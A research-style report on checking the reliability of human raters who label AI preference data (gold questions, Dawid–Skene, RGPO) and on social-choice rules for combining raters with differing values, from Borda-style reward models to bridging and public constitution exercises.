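A panel that fills every quota can still include raters who don't read the answers. Developers try to catch them by checking each rater's work. They also collect several labels for the same pair of answers and use statistics to infer the correct label. These methods can remove a lot of error when a question has a right answer, but when it doesn't, they can misclassify a careful rater with unusual views as careless.

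### Cheating among OpenAI's contractors

Cox's September 2026 report on OpenAI's contractors described the dismissals for AI use mentioned earlier. One contractor called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said that, among thousands of workers, "tons" had been caught. The training company Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it forbids using language models and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI declined to comment.

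Some contractors review the work of others. According to an internal document, these reviewers must not use AI detectors such as GPTZero because "they are not reliable". Instead, they look for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They also may not use Grammarly or AI translation. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This gives a wrongly suspected contractor little to argue against. Cox's report has no figures on how often the reviewers are right.

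Most of these signs appear only in written work, such as a critique of an answer. A contractor who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks on that answer leaves no prose for a reviewer to examine.

One contractor for several AI companies chose answers at random or picked the worst, sometimes to sabotage the training. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers. The effect depends on how many raters judge the same pair of answers. Two careful raters can outvote a saboteur, but if only one person judges each pair, the bad label goes straight into the data.

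### What each check catches

**Entry tests** identify people who lack the necessary knowledge or have misunderstood the guidelines, but they don't guarantee that those who pass will keep making an effort. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, found that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialist material, which suggests that motivation matters as well as ability.

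**Gold questions** are pairs for which the developer already knows the better answer. The developer mixes them into the ordinary work. Someone who chooses at random has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions need clear answers and should look like all the others. The developer can't learn anything about a rater from a "wrong" answer on a pair that would split people evenly, and raters who can easily spot the checks can save their effort for them.

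To find suitable pairs, the researchers picked those on which an existing reward model was most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the human label more than 90% of the time for its most confident tenth of pairs. They suggest having experts check the selection.

An experiment with 90 online raters then compared these realistic gold questions with pairs containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check in surveys. Raters who got all the realistic gold questions right were more accurate on their other work than those who missed at least one. The gap was smaller for the attention checks, probably because anyone skimming the page can still spot an instruction.

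Gold questions have to be easy, so they don't show how well a rater handles close calls. If they are chosen with a reward model, raters pass by agreeing with that earlier model. If pay depends on passing, raters have a reason to suppress their own judgment. Munir and colleagues describe workers in the Global South who guess what the client wants because they fear not being paid.

A rater who earns a fixed bonus for passing a test gains nothing by scoring above the pass mark. Adding questions makes the result more predictable, so a calculating rater can aim closer to the pass mark. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that, as the number of checks grows, pay that rises steadily with a rater's score approaches the ideal outcome faster than a pass-or-fail bonus does.

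**Repeated items** catch raters who choose at random, but they miss a saboteur who picks the worse answer both times, and probably most raters who copy their choices from a chatbot.

**Timing checks** flag work done too fast for the rater to have read the answers. But raters can easily fake slow work by leaving the page open, and an employer may demand speed. A rater of Google's AI told The Guardian about pressure to finish each task within 10 minutes, according to an extract in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

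**Second review** means that an expert judges a sample of each rater's pairs. It works poorly when the pairs are close calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a rater who judges a share η of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest:

P(rater agrees with expert) = (1 + cη) / 2

The number c measures how strongly careful raters and the expert lean the same way. If each has a 90% chance of preferring A, c is 4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.64. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who chooses at random. If each has a 60% chance of preferring A, c is 0.04, and the careful rater agrees only 52% of the time.

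Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that, on three of four real preference datasets, even an ideal expert reviewer would need to inspect between 100 and 500 labels per rater to separate fully careful raters from less careful ones. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, that could mean reviewing up to half of them. The developer might as well pay the expert to do the rating, and someone would also have to check the expert's work.

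Under one model, repeating items is the better way to check raters on close calls. If a fully careful rater repeats 95% of choices, one who is careful on only 80% of pairs will repeat 86%, no matter how evenly the population is divided. This assumes that careful people are consistent, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that an inconsistent rater may be paying attention and have no preference to report.

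In **adjudication**, a senior rater decides disputed pairs, or the original raters discuss their reasons and try to agree. This can correct slips and supply missing context. Munir and colleagues cite research in conflict zones, where disagreement about what counted as hate speech reached 71% and local experts had to explain the context. However, adjudication misses any mistake that all the raters made, and if the dispute is about values, the senior rater's opinion replaces the others.

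Because each check has different blind spots, developers need a combination. The table shows how four kinds of rater would probably fare.

| Check | Chooses at random | Deliberately picks the worse answer | Copies a chatbot | Careful, with unusual values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Can pass by making an effort once | Can pass by making an effort once | Probably passes | Passes if the test is factual |
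| Known answers | Fails | Fails | Usually passes | Passes if the questions are factual |
| Repeated items | Fails | Passes | Usually passes | Passes |
| Timing | Often fails | May pass | Often fails | Passes |
| Second review | Fails if the sample is large enough | Fails | May pass | May fail |

### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine several people's labels for the same pair is a majority vote. Suppose one answer really is better and the raters make mistakes independently. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority of three will be right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%.

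Raters are seldom equally accurate, though. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and chooses A, while two others are each right 60% of the time and choose B. The majority says B. To see which answer is more likely to be right, we can compare how probable these three votes would be in each case:

- If A is better, the probability is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If B is better, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

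If the two answers were equally likely to be better before anyone voted, the probability that A is better is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%. Six of the less accurate raters would all have to choose B to outweigh the one who chose A.

By the same calculation, a saboteur who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as a rater who is right 90% of the time, because the saboteur's vote for B is strong evidence for A. A vote from someone who chooses at random provides no information. Votes from the contractor who alternated between random and deliberately bad choices would be less informative than the saboteur's but still of some use.

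### The Dawid–Skene method

To weight votes like this, a developer has to know how accurate each rater is, and usually there are too few known answers to measure it directly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a similar problem with patient records. They wanted to estimate how often each observer made errors, even though the patient's true response was unknown. Their method works as follows:

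1. *Guess the labels.* For each pair, start with the share of votes for each answer. If two of three raters chose B, give B a probability of two thirds.
2. *Estimate each rater's error rates.* Compare the rater's labels with the current guesses. The full method keeps a separate rate for every kind of error, such as calling a tie when A is better.
3. *Re-estimate the labels.* Use the new error rates to weight the votes, as in the example above, and take into account how common each label is overall.
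4. *Repeat steps 2 and 3* until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the three raters from the example have judged thousands of pairs, and nobody knows how accurate they are. For simplicity, assume that A and B are equally likely to be better and that each rater makes both kinds of error equally often. The table covers the pairs on which the two weaker raters outvote the stronger one.

| Round | Estimated accuracy of the stronger rater | Estimated accuracy of each weaker rater | Probability that the majority is right |
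|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 67% |
| 1 | 72% | 70% | 68% |
| 2 | 72% | 68% | 64% |
| 5 | 73% | 65% | 56% |
| 11 | 76% | 64% | Just under 50% |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 20% |

At first the method gives the majority's answer. By the eleventh round its answer has changed, and it eventually recovers the raters' true accuracies. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", although it can settle on a poor solution if its starting guesses are bad.

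It can recover the accuracies from how often the raters agree with one another. The stronger rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, but the others agree with each other on only 52%. If mistakes are independent, the best explanation is that the rater who agrees most with everyone else is the most accurate. The process has to keep probabilities at each step. If the developer instead picked a winner for every pair after the first round, the stronger rater would match the winners 82% of the time and the others 76%. Those figures are too close for the stronger rater to overturn any majority, so the process would stop there.

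In simulations, Dawid–Skene can considerably outperform majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, majority vote recovered the correct label 87.3% of the time and Dawid–Skene 94.4%. When mediocre raters replaced the two bad ones, the advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points. In *STABLEVAL* (2026), up to 40% of simulated raters were adversarial. Dawid–Skene had the lowest error of the methods tested, while majority vote deteriorated sharply.

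But every simulated item had a right answer, as the method assumes. Real data can break the method's assumptions. If three of five raters copy the same chatbot, they will always agree with one another, so the method will rate all three as nearly perfect and discount the two who read the answers. The basic model also assumes that all pairs with the same true label are equally hard, so a rater who receives harder pairs looks less accurate.

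Fixed categories also cause a problem when quality is a matter of degree. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining scores from AI judges, proves that some of Dawid–Skene's error then remains no matter how much data is collected. A plain average of the scores sometimes does better.

### Dawid–Skene on preference data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid–Skene to the kind of data that developers use to train chatbots, in a method called reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO). The paper uses +1 for a preference for B in one passage and for A in another, so this report uses +1 when A is better, 0 for a tie and −1 when B is better.

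RGPO first estimates each rater's error rates and, for every pair of answers, the probability that A is better, that B is better or that they tie. A rater's reliability score is the average of the rates at which the rater gives the right label in each of these three cases. RGPO then discards pairs whose most probable label is a tie and trains on the rest, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

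On MultiPref, the scores averaged 0.646, and most were between 0.5 and 0.8. Some fell below 0.4, mainly because those raters had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. A rater who always identified the better answer but never called a tie would score only 0.67, because one of the three figures would be zero.

The share of ties rose from 12.3% under ordinary voting to 29.0% with the method on MultiPref, and from 11.7% to 31.9% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues interpret the additional ties as ambiguous pairs that voting had forced into a winner and a loser. That is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't require a "tie" to mean that two answers are equally good. The category can also include pairs on which raters are strongly divided, which RGPO then removes from the training data.

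### Did the models improve?

The researchers trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, benchmarks in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 reports both a raw win rate and one adjusted for answer length.

RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin. With DPO and MultiPref, Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The other four results, all with Qwen, fell by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. For example, Qwen's win rate on Arena-Hard with DPO and MultiPref fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

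Some of the largest gains recovered performance that had been lost in training. Training Llama with SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.6% to 12.3%. Adding RGPO raised the rate to 25.6%, still below its starting point, though the length-adjusted win rate ended up higher than before training.

Estimating the labels seems to matter more than weighting the pairs. Removing the Dawid–Skene step lowered Llama's Arena-Hard score from 46.6% to 42.5%, slightly below ordinary DPO, while removing the weighting lowered it only to 45.4%. But the size of the gain depends on a setting that controls how the weights respond to agreement. The main results use whichever of six values scored highest on Arena-Hard, and the other five scored between 44.3% and 46.2%.

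Removing extra ties also left RGPO with 19% fewer MultiPref pairs to train on. This accounts for the 19% reduction in training time, which the researchers attribute to cleaner data. RGPO did better than a filter that removed labels raters had marked as unsure or guesses, but that filter removed only about 4% of the labels. A closer comparison would have removed as many pairs as RGPO did using a simple rule, such as dropping those with the most evenly divided votes.

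The HelpSteer2 results are harder to interpret because the dataset has no rater IDs. Huang and colleagues treated the first label on every pair as one rater's, the second as another's, and so on up to six. About 1,000 people supplied the labels, so these reliability scores don't describe individual raters. Differences between the scores may partly reflect which pairs received extra labels.

### How much a contested pair counts

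To set a pair's weight, RGPO ignores ties and calculates p, the share of the remaining votes that went to A, with each vote weighted by the rater's reliability. With the default setting, the weight is:

w = ½ × (1 + tanh(1 − H))

H is the entropy of the vote, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote is evenly split. The function tanh maps 0 to 0 and 1 to about 0.76.

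A unanimous pair therefore has a weight of 0.88, a pair on which four equally reliable raters split three to one has a weight of 0.59, and an evenly split pair has a weight of 0.5. An evenly split pair still counts 57% as much as a unanimous one, although the paper calls the weight on contested pairs "minimal".

For a MultiPref request about good ways to keep food warm, two raters preferred response A and two preferred response B. RGPO labeled A the winner and kept the pair for training, so the model would learn from a label decided by small differences in the raters' estimated reliability.

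Reducing the weight further might not help. With a weight of 1 − H, which gives an evenly split pair zero weight, Llama's length-adjusted win rate was 35.5%, the same as with ordinary DPO and lower than RGPO's 38.3%. But smaller weights also make every training step smaller, which may explain the poor result.

### When a minority looks incompetent

The main objection to Dawid–Skene is that it treats agreement with the crowd as a sign of reliability. Munir and colleagues call this the "noisy sensor" fallacy because it regards people as faulty instruments measuring a single truth.

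In a hypothetical example, ten equally careful raters each click the wrong answer 10% of the time. Eight think a chatbot should be blunt, and two think it should be gentle. In five of every eight pairs of answers, only accuracy matters, so all ten raters want the same answer. In the other three, one answer is blunt and the other is gentle.

Because the eight are the majority, Dawid–Skene will treat their preferred answers as correct and estimate that they are right about 90% of the time. The two who prefer gentleness will match the inferred labels on 90% of the factual pairs but only 10% of the others, or 60% overall. They are as careful as the other raters, but they look like people who are guessing much of the time.

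Suppose that three of these people judge a new pair. One of the eight chooses the blunt answer, and both members of the minority choose the gentle one. Their estimated accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60%, as in the earlier example, so the method gives the blunt answer an 80% probability. A majority vote would choose the gentle answer, because the minority outnumbers the other side two to one on this pair.

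If all ten raters judge a pair without slips, the result is more extreme. The votes split eight to two, but the method puts the odds that the blunt answer is the "true" label at about 19 million to one. Those odds don't show that a fifth of the raters preferred the other answer.

RGPO trains the model towards a single winner and counts dissent as error when it scores the raters, which biases it against a coherent minority of raters. Huang and colleagues say that the preference it infers is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but this doesn't remove the bias.

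### Limiting the method or modelling groups

One solution is to use Dawid–Skene only for questions with a right answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: applying the designers' standards on their behalf, providing evidence about facts or a population's preferences, and deciding on their own authority. The paper argues that agreement is a suitable check when raters apply a set standard or report facts, but not when they speak for a population or exercise their own authority.

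For the cover letter, a developer could use Dawid–Skene to infer whether an answer correctly identified a missing qualification, and keep every rater's rating of the answer's tone. Raters would need a separate question for each criterion, because a single judgment of which answer is "better overall" mixes the two, and they can't be reliably separated afterward.

Another solution is to infer a separate label for each group of raters. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts a model related to Dawid–Skene so that each group has its own true label for every item. In this model, a rater either gives their group's label or answers carelessly in a personal pattern, such as usually choosing A. A rater who disagrees with the majority can therefore still count as reliable if they consistently give their own group's label.

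A test of NUTMEG used 150 simulated raters, 80% in one group and 20% in the other. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid–Skene and similar methods still recovered the majority's labels but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. Its estimates of how careful individual raters were correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes each item has the same correct label for everyone.

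NUTMEG needs many more labels per item to recover the views of a small group. Five were enough to recover a group's views with 92% accuracy when it made up 30% of the raters, but even 15 were not enough when it made up 10%. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people from each group instead of collecting more labels from everyone.

On real data, NUTMEG helped models predict how different demographic groups would rate politeness, but it made no significant difference for offensiveness. The researchers think judgments of offensiveness varied for reasons unrelated to the recorded groups. NUTMEG also assumes that attentive raters in the same group share one view. This assumption fits the demographic groups in the previous section poorly, because their members often disagreed.

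A developer without demographic data can still look for a coherent minority by checking whether low-scoring raters agree with one another. In the example with blunt and gentle answers, the two minority raters would agree on 82% of pairs, whereas two raters who were each right 60% of the time and made independent mistakes would agree on only 52%. High agreement could also mean both raters are copying the same chatbot or have misread the same instruction, so the developer would need to ask for their reasons before deciding whether to remove them.

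## How should the judgments of people with different values be combined?

Raters who prefer gentle answers to blunt ones aren't making a mistake, so no statistical method can determine which kind of answer is better. The developer still has to train a model that gives one kind or the other. The rule for combining judgments determines whose preferences the model follows, so choosing a rule means choosing between values. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, has compared such rules since the eighteenth century. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory's implications for human feedback. One lesson is that a developer who simply pools everyone's comparisons has already adopted a voting rule.

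### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C, to a question about a business plan. All the raters are careful, but 60% rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60% to 40% and beats C by the same margin, while everyone prefers B to C.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons ranks B first. If we set A's score to 0, B's is about 0.31 and C's about −1.24. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people will prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B.

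Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled models behave this way in general. If every pair of answers is equally common in the data, the model ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means their average win rate against the others. A wins 60% of the time against each rival, so its average is 60%. B wins 40% of the time against A and always beats C, so its average is 70%. C's average is 20%.

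The model fits best when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual one. In the example, the model predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time and C 82%, which averages 70%, matching B's actual average. Since an answer's average predicted win rate rises with its score, the answer with the highest average win rate must also have the highest score.

If the developer drops C, A comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Both groups rank C immediately after B, so C might just be a clumsier paraphrase of B, and including two versions of the same advice can be enough to make that advice win. This is a practical problem because language models often produce near-copies when a developer samples several answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but the developer has to decide how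 similar counts as close.

Many developers take a shortcut that changes the rule again: they take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. This ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is known as Copeland's rule. A wins both of its contests, so it now comes first. The previous sections described how much such choices can affect a trained model's toxicity, and here the choice also determines which group's preferences prevail.

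Training can then magnify a small difference in scores. RLHF multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If τ is 0.1, a gap of 0.31 multiplies the odds by more than 20. A model that started out giving A and B equally often would then choose B about 95% of the time, even though 60% of the raters prefer A.

The Borda result is exact only when the model can score each answer independently and has unlimited comparisons. A real reward model calculates all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that such a model can score an answer below one that every rater considers worse, because ranking that pair correctly would make the fit worse on other pairs.

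### What comparisons leave out

B may still be the best choice in the example, depending on how strongly people feel. Suppose each person gets a utility of 1 from their favourite answer and 0 from their least favourite. If the 60% get 0.5 from B, B's average utility is 0.7 and A's is 0.6. If they get only 0.1 from B, its average falls to 0.46 and A is better. People rank the answers the same way in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these. They also show that the pooled model gets the order right when the differences between people amount to random noise that is similar for every answer.

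They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The pooled feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This saves the majority a minor annoyance but may leave poorer students unaware that they can afford college.

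*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this kind of loss. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. For the college chatbot, suppose 80% of users get a utility of 0.6 without the grant information and 0.5 with it, while the other 20% get 0 without it and 1 with it. The average utility is 0.60 with the information and 0.48 without it, so leaving it out has a ratio of 1.25.

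In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses between two answers according to a Bradley–Terry formula, which multiplies the gap between that person's utilities for the answers by a number, β. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more. With β at 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0.8 chooses A 73% of the time, and someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A more than 99% of the time. The table shows the bounds for large values of β and unlimited data.

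| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning (explained below) | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, and at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no upper limit, depending on how the developer selects pairs |

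The exact lower bound is (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Even the best method could then leave people with only 40% of the average utility they might have had. These worst cases were constructed to be difficult, and they don't measure how much utility current chatbots lose. But they show that collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't solve the problem.

The bound also gets worse as people choose more reliably. When β is very large, a person who slightly prefers A and a person who strongly prefers it both choose A every time, so their choices don't show how strong their preferences are. Somewhat inconsistent choices can be more informative, because people choose less consistently when their preferences are weak.

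Collecting slightly more information from each rater can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify which types of people make up the population, while one is not. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Alternative rules and whom they favour

The table applies several other rules to the same three answers. The row on the worst-off group assumes that everyone gets 1 from their favourite answer, 0.5 from their second choice and 0 from their last.

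| Rule | What the model does | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all comparisons | Gives B | People whose favourite is widely acceptable |
| Compare majorities | Gives A | The majority |
| Find a policy that no other beats on average | Gives A | The majority, unless majorities form a cycle |
| Protect the worst-off group | Gives B two thirds of the time and A one third | The least satisfied group, whatever its size |
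| Train separate models | Gives A to the 60% and B to the 40% | Every group the developer recognises |
| Keep the whole distribution | Gives A 60% of the time and B 40% | Each group in proportion to its size |

**Majorities and cycles.** Taking a majority vote on each pair of answers is easy to explain, but it may not produce a winner. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. Any choice of winner is arbitrary, since two thirds of raters prefer another answer.

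**Policies that no other policy beats.** A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each answer. A "maximal lottery" is a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other policy. In the cycle above, it gives each answer a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards a maximal lottery by comparing its answers with those of other versions of itself, without first scoring each answer. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a model trained with RLHF always returned one arbitrary colour.

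Nash learning has the best possible worst-case distortion, but it offers little protection to minorities. If one answer beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the original example, the 40% would get their least favourite answer every time, whereas the pooled model would give them their favourite.

**The worst-off group.** Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, aim to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance:

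1. Start with several reward models, and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on its own raters' choices, then reassign the raters. Repeat until the groups settle.
3. Train the language model in steps. At each step, find the group whose reward model currently gives the lowest average score, and train towards that group's preferences.

In a test where GPT-4 simulated raters with two sets of preferences, an ordinary reward model predicted the larger group's choices more accurately. When the groups were the same size, it predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of that group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance.

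A language model trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by the first group's preferences and 60% judged by the second's. A model trained with ordinary RLHF on the ten-to-one data won 55% and 45%. The test used only 50 prompts, so each figure is uncertain, but the smaller group also did better with MaxMin-RLHF on two other sets of preferences. In an experiment with GPT-2, a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF satisfied both groups, but this was easier because their preferences were compatible.

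Finding the "worst-off" group also requires comparing scores between groups. A Bradley–Terry model fixes only the gaps between scores, so raising all of one group's scores by the same amount could make another group look worse off. The developer therefore has to choose a common scale, which can determine which group is protected. A tiny group that nothing satisfies could also determine the model's behaviour for everybody. According to *MPO* (2025), the method is resource-intensive because it needs several reward models, and its training can be unstable.

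People with different values often don't need to receive the same answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains one policy that responds differently to different groups. The policy learns from a single comparison per person, and it gives people who belong to several groups a blend of what suits each group. As the data grow, each group's distortion is guaranteed to be no worse than the best bound for the whole population.

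The researchers tested the method on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They looked at six overlapping groups, including parents and people who work from home. For whichever group fared worst, the average distortion was 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.12 when coffees were served at random. Nash learning increased average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than random service did. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at some of the data. Coffee is also an easy case because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else.

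Developers can also personalise the reward model. Training a separate one for every user would take too much data, so personalisation methods typically learn a few shared reward models and estimate each user's mix of them from a handful of choices. This works well for matters of taste, such as whether feedback on a cover letter should be blunt or gentle. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can predict one user's preferences perfectly without representing the disagreements in a population. Developers also still need a default for new users, about whom they know nothing.

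A model can also reproduce the spread of opinion instead of choosing one answer. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model to match the shares of Americans who gave each answer to survey questions. The average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.13 on questions it hadn't seen, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* unexpectedly caused the model to lose its creative abilities.

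Matching the share of people who hold each view is useful for simulating a survey but less useful for giving advice. If 60% of users prefer answer A and the rest prefer B, a model that gave A to a random 60% of users and B to the others would give 52% their favourite, compared with 60% if everyone received A. On a contested question, such as whether a city should have more car-free streets, a single answer that fairly explains the main positions may serve people better. Wu and Bodhwani treat covering the range of views as a separate goal from matching their shares, because a view can be worth explaining even if few people hold it.

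### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Bridging methods look for answers that people approve of even though they usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to decide which user-written corrections to show beneath posts. Its core model predicts each rating as follows:

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

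The system learns these numbers from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If people with positions similar to the note's like it and people with opposite positions dislike it, the last term accounts for the pattern and the note gets little credit for helpfulness. X shows a note only if its helpfulness is high enough.

Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp and 20% to another. Note X has 90% approval in the larger camp and 10% in the smaller one, or 74% overall. Note Y has 65% approval in each camp. A majority vote would favour X. If the camps' positions are +1 and −1, and we ignore differences in leniency, the model fits X's ratings as 0.5 plus or minus 0.4, depending on the camp, and Y's as 0.65 for both camps. Y wins because 0.65 is higher than 0.5. Camp size no longer affects the result, so the larger camp cannot win just by recruiting more raters.

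*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li et al., 2025) proposes that language models write notes alongside people, while human raters with different viewpoints still decide which notes to show. X began a pilot of AI-written notes in 2025. The ratings could also be used to train the models to write better notes, which the paper calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. The paper warns that raters may approve a polished note that is wrong, and training would then reward the polish. As with the other methods, when raters share a mistake, bridging can train the model to repeat it.

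Bridging also depends on which disagreements the model detects. If raters mostly split by political party, a note that both sides like can pass even if it is unfair to a religious minority within each party.

### Asking the public

Developers can also ask people what rules a model should follow, instead of inferring them from ratings. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot on the online platform Polis. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang, Siddarth and co-authors described the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

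Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and the team favoured statements with support in both. Polis measures this shared support by multiplying the two groups' levels of support. Note X would score 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and note Y would score 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42. After removing duplicates and rewording the statements, the team had a public constitution that shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own.

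Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The public's model was less biased on a test covering nine social categories, and the two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics. Public input can therefore shape a working model without making it less capable, though these results don't show that participants would have preferred the resulting model. An AI still had to interpret the principles, and Halpern and colleagues note that someone also has to decide what happens when two principles conflict.

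*Collective alignment* (2025) reports a further exercise that OpenAI ran after pilot studies with around 1,000 people. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four answers to each prompt and explaining their ranking. Participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

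An AI judge, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time. But OpenAI acknowledges that the judge had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

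To turn the rankings into changes, OpenAI looked for widely shared preferences instead of using a fixed voting rule. Either a researcher or an AI model drafted amendments, and staff then adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. It did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica.

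The post announced changes to a document and reported no measured changes in how a model behaves. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. The exercise was closer to a consultation than a vote, since the public supplied evidence and the company made the decisions.

### Bland answers, strategic raters and unacceptable majorities

A common objection to seeking consensus is that it produces bland answers. Halpern and colleagues report this as the classic criticism of the Borda count, which can favour an answer that everyone finds tolerable over one that many love and others hate. Bridging has the same tendency. This is a serious drawback when the user asks for a poem. Offering several different poems or learning the user's taste would be better than looking for one that offends nobody.

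Consensus is more attractive when everyone has to live with the same result, as with a public correction or a chatbot's default behaviour. A compromise need not be bland. In the example with three answers, B is the favourite of 40% of people and the second choice of everyone else. Developers can also set a minimum level of broad approval and choose the best answer that meets it, so that a vivid answer isn't rejected for a dull one that slightly more people find acceptable.

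Raters may also vote strategically. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the 60% want A but the pooled model ranks B first. If they all pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and A would win with 0.6. Just over a third of them would be enough to make A win.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that any voting rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible winners can reward dishonest voting, unless one voter always decides. Hired raters have little reason to vote dishonestly, because they usually see only a few pairs, don't know how others will vote and may never use the model. The risk is greater when a developer collects votes from the public, because an organised group could coordinate its votes. A group that understood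 bridging might even pose as its opponents by voting with them on unrelated matters. Choosing participants at random, instead of accepting whoever turns up, makes coordination harder.

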